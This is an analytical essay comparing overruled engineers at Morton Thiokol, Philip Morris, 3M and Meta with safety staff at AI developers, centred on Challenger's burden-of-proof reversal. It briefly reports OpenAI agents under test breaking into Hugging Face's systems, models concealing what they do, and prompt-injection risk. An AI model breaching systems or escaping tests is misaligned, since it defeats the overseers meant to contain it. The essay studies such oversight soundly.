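# What overruled industrial engineers can teach safety staff at AI developers

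## The industrial cases, AI safety staff, and what a comparison can show

The engineers and scientists who develop a product are often the first to learn that it is dangerous, but they seldom decide whether their company sells it. Dissent here means an objection to a company's decision, on grounds of risk, from an insider with relevant knowledge. Managers overrule a dissenter when they receive the objection, have the authority to act on it, and go ahead anyway. Courts, historians and accident investigators have documented this sequence in spaceflight, tobacco, chemicals and social media. Since 2024, several researchers have left the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, with complaints that closely resemble the older ones. But similar complaints can have different causes, and the older cases are less alike than their reputations suggest.

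### Four cases from industry

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints against hot gas. Its engineers had seen signs since 1981 that gas sometimes burned past the inner ring. Six months before the accident, as The Public's Radio recounts, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before the launch, Boisjoly, Bob Ebeling and other engineers asked for a delay because cold stiffens the rubber. Thiokol's executives backed them at first, but reversed themselves after NASA's booster managers pushed back. Four senior officials responsible for the launch later testified that they had never heard of the engineers' objection. A presidential commission called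 the loss "an accident rooted in history". NASA changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team.

In the tobacco industry, the warning was about addiction. Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, who studied nicotine for Philip Morris in the early 1980s, found that rats would press a lever to dose themselves with it. Executives blocked publication and closed the laboratory in 1984. Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at Brown and Williamson until the company dismissed him in 1993. He later said on national television that the company manipulated nicotine. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. In 2006 a federal judge found that the industry had deceived the public for decades.

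3M made PFOS, a fluorinated chemical that was used in stain repellents and does not break down in nature. Its own scientists found PFOS in the blood of people who had never worked with it. Richard Purdy, an environmental scientist at the company, pressed managers to tell the Environmental Protection Agency more. He resigned in 1999 and sent the agency a copy of his resignation letter. The following year, 3M announced that it would phase out PFOS. In 2023 it agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over contamination by PFOS and related chemicals.

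Starting in 2019, researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, reported that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. State prosecutors later alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had overruled staff who wanted to keep a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Frances Haugen, a product manager, gave internal documents to the press and to regulators in 2021, and dozens of states sued Meta in 2023. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) put a proposed Meta settlement of August 2026 at $17 billion. That figure comes from a small news site and should be checked against court papers.

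### Safety staff and the people who decide

Safety staff at a frontier developer find, measure or reduce the risks of its models. Some test models before release, for instance to see whether they could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Others do alignment research, which tries to make models follow human intentions and values. Part of that research concerns monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. Security staff keep intruders away from the models and, increasingly, keep models from escaping during tests. Others write the safety report that the company publishes with each major launch.

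David Robinson had that last job at OpenAI. In a resignation essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that he had overseen the reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident usually called the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, examine its internal records. Safety researcher Tomek Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, according to his account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues around the start of October, for reasons the two sides dispute.

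People in these jobs advise on releases but don't decide them. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the outcome. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that month that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under the advisory group, whose leadership rotates every year. The board committee dates from May 2024, and OpenAI announced that September that the committee would become an independent oversight body, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the 2024 and 2025 safety policies gave the decision to the chief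 executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer.

In principle, a worrying test result goes from the tester to a team lead, into a report for the advisory group, and then to the chief executive. Someone who thinks that route has failed can write to the board. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang wrote to board members, both committees and a Mission Advisory Council on 8 October 2026, when they no longer worked at OpenAI.

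The people along the route also change often, so an objection that took months to assemble may reach someone who has just arrived. Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety teams at OpenAI, left in 2026, and a vice president, Mia Glaese, took over those teams, according to a timeline in Gizmodo. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in August the company folded its Preparedness team, which had tested models for catastrophic misuse, into other groups.

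Boisjoly's warning had to pass from a contractor to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, and then to the launch team, but it stopped at Marshall. A frontier AI developer builds, tests and releases a model within one company, so a concern has a better chance of reaching the person who decides. But NASA was a customer with its own engineers, and it could have refused to fly. No outside customer has to agree in this way before an AI model is released, at least in the United States.

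AI safety staff also have different training from the industrial engineers. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never, as far as he knew, met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who had led the company's Mission Alignment team, called the core of that criticism "substantial and correct". This matters for the comparison because Thiokol's engineers could cite a specific limit, no launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and were still overruled. A tester who finds that a model sometimes conceals what it is doing has no limit of comparable standing to cite.

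### When a pattern transfers

Almost any two organisations look alike if described generally enough, so a comparison between a rocket contractor and an AI company needs a test that it could fail. A pattern must meet three criteria to transfer: its mechanism can be stated plainly as cause and effect, the conditions that the mechanism needs exist at AI developers, and documented AI cases show the mechanism at work. If a pattern meets only the first two, it is a forecast of what may happen at AI developers.

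Some NASA officials never heard the objection because managers in the middle passed up a conclusion ("the boosters are ready") and left out the disagreement behind it. This happens when information passes through several layers and each one reports only its conclusion. OpenAI's advisory group may shorten that chain or may itself be such a layer, depending on how much of a tester's doubt its recommendation conveys. General unhappiness among former staff, however widespread, would not be enough to document a case, which would require tracing a particular concern from the person who raised it to the point where it stopped.

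The AI cases are less well documented than the industrial ones. In all four of the older cases, congressional hearings and lawsuits forced the release of memos. For AI, much of the evidence comes from people who have left and from companies with good reason to contradict them. The October dismissals are typical. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, with no details. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts but does not establish which is right. Outsiders can tell that three people who had argued for monitorability and outside scrutiny lost their jobs, but not whether they lost them for that reason.

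### Selection and hindsight

Everyone who studies Challenger knows of Boisjoly, who opposed the launch, but hardly anyone could name an engineer who was overruled before a flight that returned safely. There must be many, since cautious engineers object to many things, but no commission investigates a safe landing. The famous cases are therefore those in which events vindicated the engineer, and they can't be used to estimate how often overruled engineers are right, a figure nobody has for aerospace or AI.

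The forgotten objectors may have been right. According to *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5, which is close to the engineers' estimate. Challenger was lost after 24 safe shuttle flights. If the risk on each flight is 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 79 per cent. An engineer who judged the danger accurately and objected before every flight would therefore most likely have looked unreasonable throughout that period.

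AI also has a possible false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics still cite the episode as crying wolf. OpenAI acted on the concern in that case, and such cases are another gap in the record. When management accepts a concern, it delays a launch or adds a safeguard, and the press usually doesn't report it. OpenAI's research leaders said in October 2026 that safety debates "happen every day" there. If so, the disputes that reach the newspapers are a small and unrepresentative share of the total, though OpenAI is not a neutral source on how the rest turn out.

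Hindsight distorts how people judge the cases that do survive. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in three experiments published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. In the first, students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the event ended and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so most of those four received a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

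Readers who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, and readers who believed that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The corresponding averages were 21 and 38 per cent for a Gurkha victory, and 12 and 27 per cent for a peace settlement, which uninformed readers considered the least likely result. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had heard an ending to answer as they would have without it, and in the third, to answer as other students who had not heard it would. They couldn't disregard the ending, so they overestimated what they would have known and what the other students knew, mostly without realizing it.

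The evidence against launching Challenger was less clear the night before than it seems now. Brian Russell, then a program manager at Thiokol, recalled 40 years later that the engineers had not been on "a rock-solid foundation", because gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75 degrees. Ebeling and a few others expected an explosion at ignition, and some of them felt relief when the shuttle cleared the tower, but the disaster came later in the flight. None of this excuses the decision to launch, but anyone who now finds the evidence overwhelming is judging it with knowledge of the outcome, as Fischhoff's students did when they read about the Gurkhas.

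Hindsight bias affects AI warnings unevenly. The Hugging Face breach has happened, and it will make earlier worries about agents escaping their tests look more precise. The gravest harms that safety staff warn about have not happened and perhaps never will, so those warnings get no such benefit. They look vague and speculative beside Boisjoly's memo, partly because he had damaged hardware to point to and partly because we know what happened afterward. The best protection against this bias is to judge a warning by documents written before the outcome and by what the person who received it could have known at the time.

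### Vaughan's reading of Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study an organisation that had broken rules, and Challenger seemed an obvious choice. She told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that the commission's report gave the impression of "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". Then she read the underlying documents in the National Archives. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) rejected the story that managers knowingly risked lives to keep a schedule. NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it.

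She found a repeating cycle. When a flight came back with a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Nobody could watch the O-rings during a flight, so engineers inspected them afterwards, tried a fix such as heat-resistant putty, and took the next safe return as a sign that it had worked. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so a cautious standard in 1977 became a very risky one by 1986, although nobody had ever proposed a change of that size.

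Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The journalist Jerry Useem, quoted in the University of Chicago Press's *The Normalization of Deviance*, describes it as circumstances that count as "not okay" slowly coming to count as "okay". A definition in Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* adds that insiders have grown used to the deviance and don't see it, though outsiders do.

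If she is right, an investigator would have found no NASA manager who knowingly broke the rules, and may find no such manager at an AI developer. It is more useful to ask whether the developer compares a new model with a threshold fixed in advance or with the last model it released without disaster. Compliance with a company's own safety framework would be weak evidence of safety, since the company can revise the framework between releases. Safety staff who signed off on earlier exceptions would also have less standing to object to the next one. Thiokol's engineers, for example, had tolerated leaking joints for five years.

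Her account explains the long run of flights before January 1986 better than it explains the last evening, when executives dropped a recommendation that their own engineers were still defending. Boisjoly continued to blame Thiokol and NASA. Her account also doesn't fit the tobacco case, where a judge found deliberate deception. A fixed threshold helps against drift, but a firm that hides its findings can satisfy any threshold on paper, so concealment needs a different remedy.

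### Published comparisons between Challenger and AI

*Reflections on safety* is by a former spacecraft test engineer who was on the launch console when an uncrewed supply rocket exploded in 2014. It draws on the appendix that the physicist Richard Feynman wrote for the Challenger commission and finds the same faults in AI development: a race that leaves evaluation behind, systems that their makers don't understand, and a weak safety culture. Feynman's remark that an unexpected result is a warning even when nothing breaks applies well to models that behave in ways nobody designed. The essay offers little evidence about dissent, because it describes an industry's habits and cites no AI case in which somebody objected and was overruled.

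Johann Rehberger's version is better because it is narrower. Willison (2025) quotes his argument about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Rehberger argues that companies let models act on untrusted text, usually see nothing go wrong, and so drop human checks; they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He describes a mechanism and specifies when it operates, which is after repeated use without visible harm. But Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely on AI, summarises the underlying idea as organisations getting away with "ignoring safety protocols", which is close to the reading that Vaughan's archive work overturned.

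In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison went on to forecast that coding agent security would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year. Many people, himself included, let these agents run with almost unlimited permissions on their computers. The Hugging Face breach followed about six months later. It only partly matches his forecast, because it involved a developer's own agents, which it was testing, rather than assistants on users' machines.

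*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026) comes closest to describing work inside a frontier developer. Its main example is Anthropic's disclosure, in its safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, that staff who were short of time had used the model to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation. The essay also cites Anthropic's early promise to define its next tier of safeguards, ASL-4, before training models that needed the tier below. A model triggered the lower tier in May 2025, and ASL-4 was still undefined in April 2026. The second example is stronger because a written standard that weakens as releases continue is roughly what Vaughan described.

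The essay says that "Engineers at Thiokol raised objections and were overruled", but it compares them only with concerns recorded in Anthropic's reports, without naming an objector or explaining who decided against whom. Publishing an awkward fact about one's own tests is also close to the opposite of what the Marshall officials did. The essay also overstates the contrast with Apollo, which it describes as a patient programme in which schedule pressure never moved a milestone. Apollo took gambles too, though few people remember them as gambles because they succeeded. In 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon ahead of the planned order because the lunar lander was late and a Soviet flight seemed near.

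Others have used Challenger to argue about how a company should organise its safety work. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the author argued for integrating safety into every function of AI development. A reader objected that Challenger shows the danger of ignoring a safety team and is no argument for going without one. The author replied that the post did not oppose safety personnel. Neither side considered who the dissenters were. Boisjoly and Ebeling were engineers at the company that built the boosters, not members of a separate safety department. Their role was about as integrated as safety work can be, and their managers still overruled them.

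## Who has to prove what before a launch

When there is little evidence about a danger, whether a launch goes ahead often depends on who has to supply the proof. Doubt delays the launch if the people who want it must show that it is safe, but not if the people who want to wait must show that it is unsafe. A burden-of-proof reversal happens when an organisation that used to ask for proof of safety starts to ask for proof of danger. This can happen without new evidence or a change in the written rules, so the people involved may not notice it.

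NASA's procedure put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready, and NASA officials reviewed those claims at successively higher levels. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project, described these reviews to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986). Reviewers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center made him explain every major defect and why the booster could fly with it, and they hassled him over very small ones. He found this unpleasant but thought it was how things should be.

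### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Crosswinds had stopped a launch attempt that day, and managers rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. The alarm began at about 1 pm Florida time, when an official at NASA's Marshall center asked a Thiokol manager whether the predicted cold worried the company, according to the chronology published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Ebeling gathered Boisjoly and other engineers in Utah, and they were adamant that the forecast temperature was far below any they had data for.

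Late in the afternoon Ebeling telephoned McDonald, who was in Florida for the launch. Ebeling had heard that the temperature might fall to 18 degrees Fahrenheit overnight. McDonald checked and got a forecast of 22 at the coldest hour and 26 at launch time. He wanted Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, to take part, and he asked the engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature and explain why. He said this should be an engineering decision, not one for programme managers.

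In a first call at 5:45, Thiokol's people suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into. The group agreed to talk again that evening with the data in front of them.

The second call began at about 8:45. The engineers worried that in the cold, a booster's primary O-ring might seal too late. When a booster ignites, hot gas pushes the primary ring across its groove and into the gap it has to seal. For roughly the first 170 thousandths of a second, a secondary ring behind it can serve as a backup. After that, the pressure moves the metal parts of the joint and the backup becomes unreliable. Cold hardens the rubber and thickens the grease around it, so the primary ring moves more slowly. Boisjoly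 compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

Boisjoly's main evidence came from the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F. Gas had blown past the primary ring in both boosters and blackened the grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder launch had left much more soot. Others on the call asked him to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnie Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back.

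Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53 degrees or warmer, the lowest temperature at which any shuttle had flown.

NASA officials challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53 degrees, but none of them ordered the company to change it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Reinartz had understood that the motor was qualified for temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees. Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. With a 53-degree limit, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April. Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, what he recommended. Kilminster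 said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice, and soon afterwards he asked for five minutes off the line.

The private caucus lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive in the room, began by saying the company had to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and then polled the managers. All four (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who headed the space division) were for launching. Mason testified that he had left the engineers out of the poll because he already knew they would not be unanimous.

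He gave two technical reasons for the decision. In tests, a ring had still sealed with about three times as much rubber cut away as the gas had eroded in January 1985. And if the primary ring failed to seal, the secondary ring would be in position to do so. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, questioned him closely about the backup. Since December 1982 NASA had listed the joint as "Criticality 1", a category for parts that have no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle, so Thiokol's managers weren't supposed to count on the secondary ring.

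Around 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line and read out the reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing with a signature, which McDonald thought was abnormal. McDonald refused to sign, so Kilminster signed the page in Utah and faxed it to Florida. Newspapers later wrote that Kilminster had overruled McDonald. McDonald corrected them, saying he had chosen not to sign because he thought the recommendation should come from the engineers who knew the joint best. He kept arguing after the call ended, telling the NASA managers that if anything went wrong, he wouldn't want to be the one explaining to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualified range.

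### How "inconclusive" changed sides

The standard of proof changed during the meeting without anyone announcing it, as Thiokol's treatment of inconclusive data shows. Before the caucus, by Mason's account, his people could not reach a clear conclusion about the effect of cold, so they thought it right to stay within their flight experience. After the caucus, the page Kilminster signed conceded that the temperature data were "not conclusive" but recommended launching.

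McDonald, listening in Florida, heard nothing new in the reasons Kilminster read out. Mason said the cut-ring tests had not come across clearly earlier in the evening, so the managers did have something to add. But those tests were about how much damage a ring could survive. Boisjoly and Thompson were worried about how fast it would move, and the company had learned nothing more about that between nine and 11 pm.

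William Rogers, the commission's chairman, asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund answered that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that on this evening "the roles kind of switched". His team had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. He realised that the roles had switched only several days later. McDonald also told the commission that the contractor had always had to prove that it was ready, and "in this case, we had to prove it wasn't". Boisjoly quoted a colleague who said much the same. All three men had reason to remember being under pressure, but Lund's account is the most persuasive because he admitted that he should have noticed the switch and didn't.

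Others remembered the evening differently. Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion had been much like many earlier ones. Mulloy also had a point, because a flight programme can't work if anyone can create a launch rule the night before, and it is reasonable to ask a person who wants a new rule to justify it. But none of his 24 successful flights had been colder than 53 degrees, so they were poor evidence of how the rings would behave at 29, the temperature Thiokol now predicted for them. He might also have consulted an older rule, a specification for the whole shuttle that gave its launch range as 31 to 99 degrees. The forecast of 26 was below even that. McDonald learned of the specification only afterwards.

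Richard Feynman, who also sat on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly and the other engineers had been trying to prove something mostly false, that the seals would fail in the cold. Challenger's two boosters had six of these joints, and five of them held on the day of the launch.

The commission made one explicit finding about the burden of proof, and it concerned ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, learned before dawn on launch day that a lot of ice had formed there. Its managers told NASA that they could not assure that it was safe to fly. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, didn't take this as a no, because it didn't sound like Rockwell's usual objections. The commission considered Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but still found that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe".

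Ice did not cause the accident, which makes the episode more useful as evidence. Within about twelve hours, NASA managers reacted in much the same way to two contractors' doubts about unrelated hazards. This looks more like a habit in how they responded to doubts than a judgement on the quality of Boisjoly's data.

The commission concluded that Thiokol reversed its position on the O-rings at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. This finding about motive fits with what Lund said, because a manager who wants to please a customer will find it much easier to do so if he believes the objectors have failed to prove their case.

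### The quarrel over the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had themselves to blame for much of this. The cover of his *Visual and Statistical Thinking* shows the graph he believed they should have drawn. It plots an index of O-ring damage against joint temperature, with a point for each launch. A band at 26 to 29 degrees marks the forecast for Challenger, far to the left of every earlier flight. According to Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* (2012), Tufte thought the worst fault of the original charts was that they arranged the data by launch date instead of by temperature.

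The engineers made another, probably more serious, mistake by showing only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Among those flights, bad results at 53 and 75 degrees seem to cancel out. Including the undamaged flights reveals the link between cold and damage. In its report, the presidential commission counted damage on only four of 21 launches at 61 degrees or warmer, and on every colder launch. datavis.ca, a site about statistical graphics, calls the omission a disastrous blunder but doubts that anyone should have expected a sophisticated analysis in the few hours available.

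Boisjoly and three co-authors replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002). The paper argues that the engineers opposed the launch because the forecast was far outside their experience, and that this was reason enough. The engineers had asked for the data they needed to explain the heavy soot of January 1985, but had not received it. They had also warned their managers and NASA that flying on without an explanation could be catastrophic. The paper concludes that the engineers met their professional and ethical obligations. Boisjoly was hardly a neutral judge of that, but the sworn testimony supports him on the missing data.

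Tufte's graph also has a weakness. Its axis is joint temperature, but the lower end of the forecast band, 26 degrees, matches the air temperature that McDonald passed on to Utah, not the 29 degrees Thiokol predicted for the rings. The difference is small, but the engineers were arguing about the temperature of the rubber. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a set of course notes, adds that the scatterplot makes it easy to find patterns in very few points. It argues that the real story of Challenger is that a bad decision process can keep good analysis from being heard.

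Tufte is right about the charts. Mason testified that his group had looked for a correlation between erosion and temperature and that "there really wasn't any", and a graph of all the flights might have changed his mind. But that doesn't mean the engineers were to blame for the launch. Their charts were good enough under NASA's normal burden of proof, because the shuttle had never flown below 53 degrees, nobody knew what would happen at 29, and whoever wanted to fly had to find out first. The engineers needed a better graph only because the burden had moved to them. Even Tufte's graph has no flights below 53 degrees, and a manager who wanted proof of failure could have called that inconclusive too.

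### What a two-day wait was worth

In a 1989 article, three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, worked out what the data could have shown. They fitted a logistic regression to the record of 23 launches before the accident to estimate how the probability of O-ring damage changed with temperature. Using this and a model of how damage leads to disaster, they estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees was "at least" 13 per cent. Postponing the launch until it was 60 degrees would have reduced the probability to "at least" 2 per cent. The University of Waterloo uses the article's introduction to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

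People usually quote these figures without the "at least", but both are lower bounds, so the gap of 11 percentage points between them is a rough guide and not a minimum. The estimate for 31 degrees extends a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. The paper was also written three years after the accident, when everyone knew which relationship to look for.

With those cautions, the numbers can go into a simple decision rule. Delay when

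(risk now − risk after delay) × loss > cost of delay.

Delay lowers the risk from 0.13 to 0.02, a reduction of 0.11, and 1 divided by 0.11 is about 9.1. Delay is therefore the better choice if losing the shuttle would be more than about nine times as bad as waiting. The paper's other summary figures, which allow for uncertainty in the estimates, put the multiple between six and nine.

The wait for warmer weather would have been short. During the teleconference, a NASA manager at the launch site said that morning temperatures would probably be back in the fifties by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch. McDonald suggested launching on the afternoon of the planned day, when he expected 48 to 50 degrees, but heard that NASA had already rejected the idea because of weather or visibility at an emergency landing site overseas. General Donald Kutyna, another commissioner, asked Mason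 why Thiokol couldn't have waited a day. Mason said they wouldn't have gained any more information, and Kutyna replied that they would have gained temperature.

A call that McDonald overheard suggests how much money NASA was willing to lose to keep the launch date. Rough seas had driven off the ships that recovered the boosters after each flight, so a morning launch would probably mean losing the parachutes and some other parts. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, asked Mulloy what that hardware was worth. Mulloy said it was close to a million dollars and that he had enough in stock. They decided to go ahead. Even if waiting until Thursday had cost a hundred times as much, it would have been worthwhile under the rule as long as losing Challenger cost more than about $900 million. NASA later spent well over that on a replacement orbiter, and that figure leaves out the value of the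 seven lives lost.

A demand for proof of danger gives the opposite answer. At a 13 per cent risk, the joints will probably hold, so an engineer who must show that a disaster is more likely than not will fail, and the shuttle will fly. Proving danger "beyond a shadow of a doubt", as Boisjoly's colleague put it, would be impossible. Managers who set that test leave out how bad the loss would be and how easily they could reduce the risk. Demanding absolute proof of safety fails too, because the shuttle would never have flown. Even at 60 degrees, the risk was at least 2 per cent.

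Few people at NASA would have made such a calculation at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything," and attributes part of the accident to the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis.

### Where AI developers put the burden

AI developers have adopted the cautious burden of proof for part of the process. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that the company could no longer rule out the need, as it had for earlier models. In February 2026 OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treated that model as "High" risk for cyberattacks, also as a precaution. That August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity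 risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the highest level, Critical, for a model it had not yet released.

This puts a model tester in a much better position than Boisjoly was. If her tests don't settle whether the model would help a criminal break into a power station, the stricter category applies, and colleagues who want the looser one have to find the evidence for it.

But a classification doesn't stop a launch. OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The label did have consequences, since OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, and the version for the general public refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Once a developer has accepted the stricter category, though, the question becomes whether the safeguards are good enough.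 A doubter may then have to prove that they will fail, which is the position Lund was in. Outsiders can't tell who had to prove what inside OpenAI in those weeks.

At Anthropic the burden has moved in the other direction. The company used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also said its thresholds had been hard to apply because tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed one.

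The argument about rivals fits the decision rule if "risk" means the risk from all developers together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would cut the risk from Anthropic's own models from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but that rivals would gain ground and the risk from their models would rise from 3 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The total would rise from 5 per cent to 5.5 per cent, so a pause would be a mistake even if it cost nothing. The argument could therefore be right, but nobody has measured how rivals respond to a pause, and every developer can make the same argument about its rivals.

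It also changes what an objector inside the company has to show. Under the old promise, a researcher who thought a model was too dangerous for its safeguards only had to make that case. Now she may also have to show that the company has a significant lead, which depends on competitors' unreleased models. She can't test that, and the executives who would have to order the pause know more about it than she does. This is a heavier burden than anything in Thiokol's procedures.

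In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company would break under pressure is of little use to its staff, and changing such a promise publicly is better than ignoring it.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a more demanding rule that would require safety cases before training runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the author can't make the argument, the work stops, so the burden of proof is again on whoever wants to proceed, as it was under NASA's procedure. The timing also makes sense, because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and a safety case due only at release would have come too late.

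The page that Kilminster signed was a safety case of a sort, since it named the hazard, gave evidence and drew a conclusion. It also shows how the method can fail. The managers drew up the reasons themselves, and Boisjoly didn't see the final version until the next day. It relied on a backup that NASA's own classification excluded. Worst of all, people further up thought it settled the matter. William Lucas, Marshall's director, knew by 5 am that some people at Thiokol had opposed launching below 53 degrees. Asked why he hadn't told his colleagues in the launch chain, he cited the signed document. So a safety case needs a reader, perhaps an embedded evaluator, who can question its authors and send it back. Staff who disagree also need to see it before it goes out.

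The mechanism behind the Challenger pattern is clear, and AI developers have the conditions for it, above all tests that often end in "we can't tell". But no public account of an AI release is as detailed as the sworn testimony of Lund, McDonald and Boisjoly, who described how the burden of proof shifted to the engineers who opposed the launch. We can therefore only predict that people who object to an AI release will face the same reversal. The evidence on company policy is better but mixed. Developers accept the burden of proof when they classify a model, but are less willing to accept it when it could mean having to stop.

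### False alarms and limits set in advance

Many people in the industry would reply that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, so a company that had to do so before launch would never release one. An O-ring has one function, and engineers can test it across a range of temperatures. People use a general-purpose model for purposes its developer never thought of, and some users try to misuse it.

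This is a good argument against requiring absolute proof, but not against putting the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody could have proved the shuttle safe either. Mason told the commission that some uncertainty always remains and that the question is how much, which is true in general. If the standard is certainty, whoever has the burden of proof loses, so choosing who has it decides whether to launch. The standard should therefore be lower than certainty.

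False alarms are a more serious problem, and the decision rule helps to show how many to expect. By the statisticians' figures, 13 of 100 launches at 31 degrees would end in disaster, compared with two if NASA had waited each time for 60 degrees. Waiting would therefore prevent 11 disasters, or about one for every nine delays. The other eight delays would look pointless afterwards, but all nine would be worth it if losing a shuttle is more than nine times as bad as a delay.

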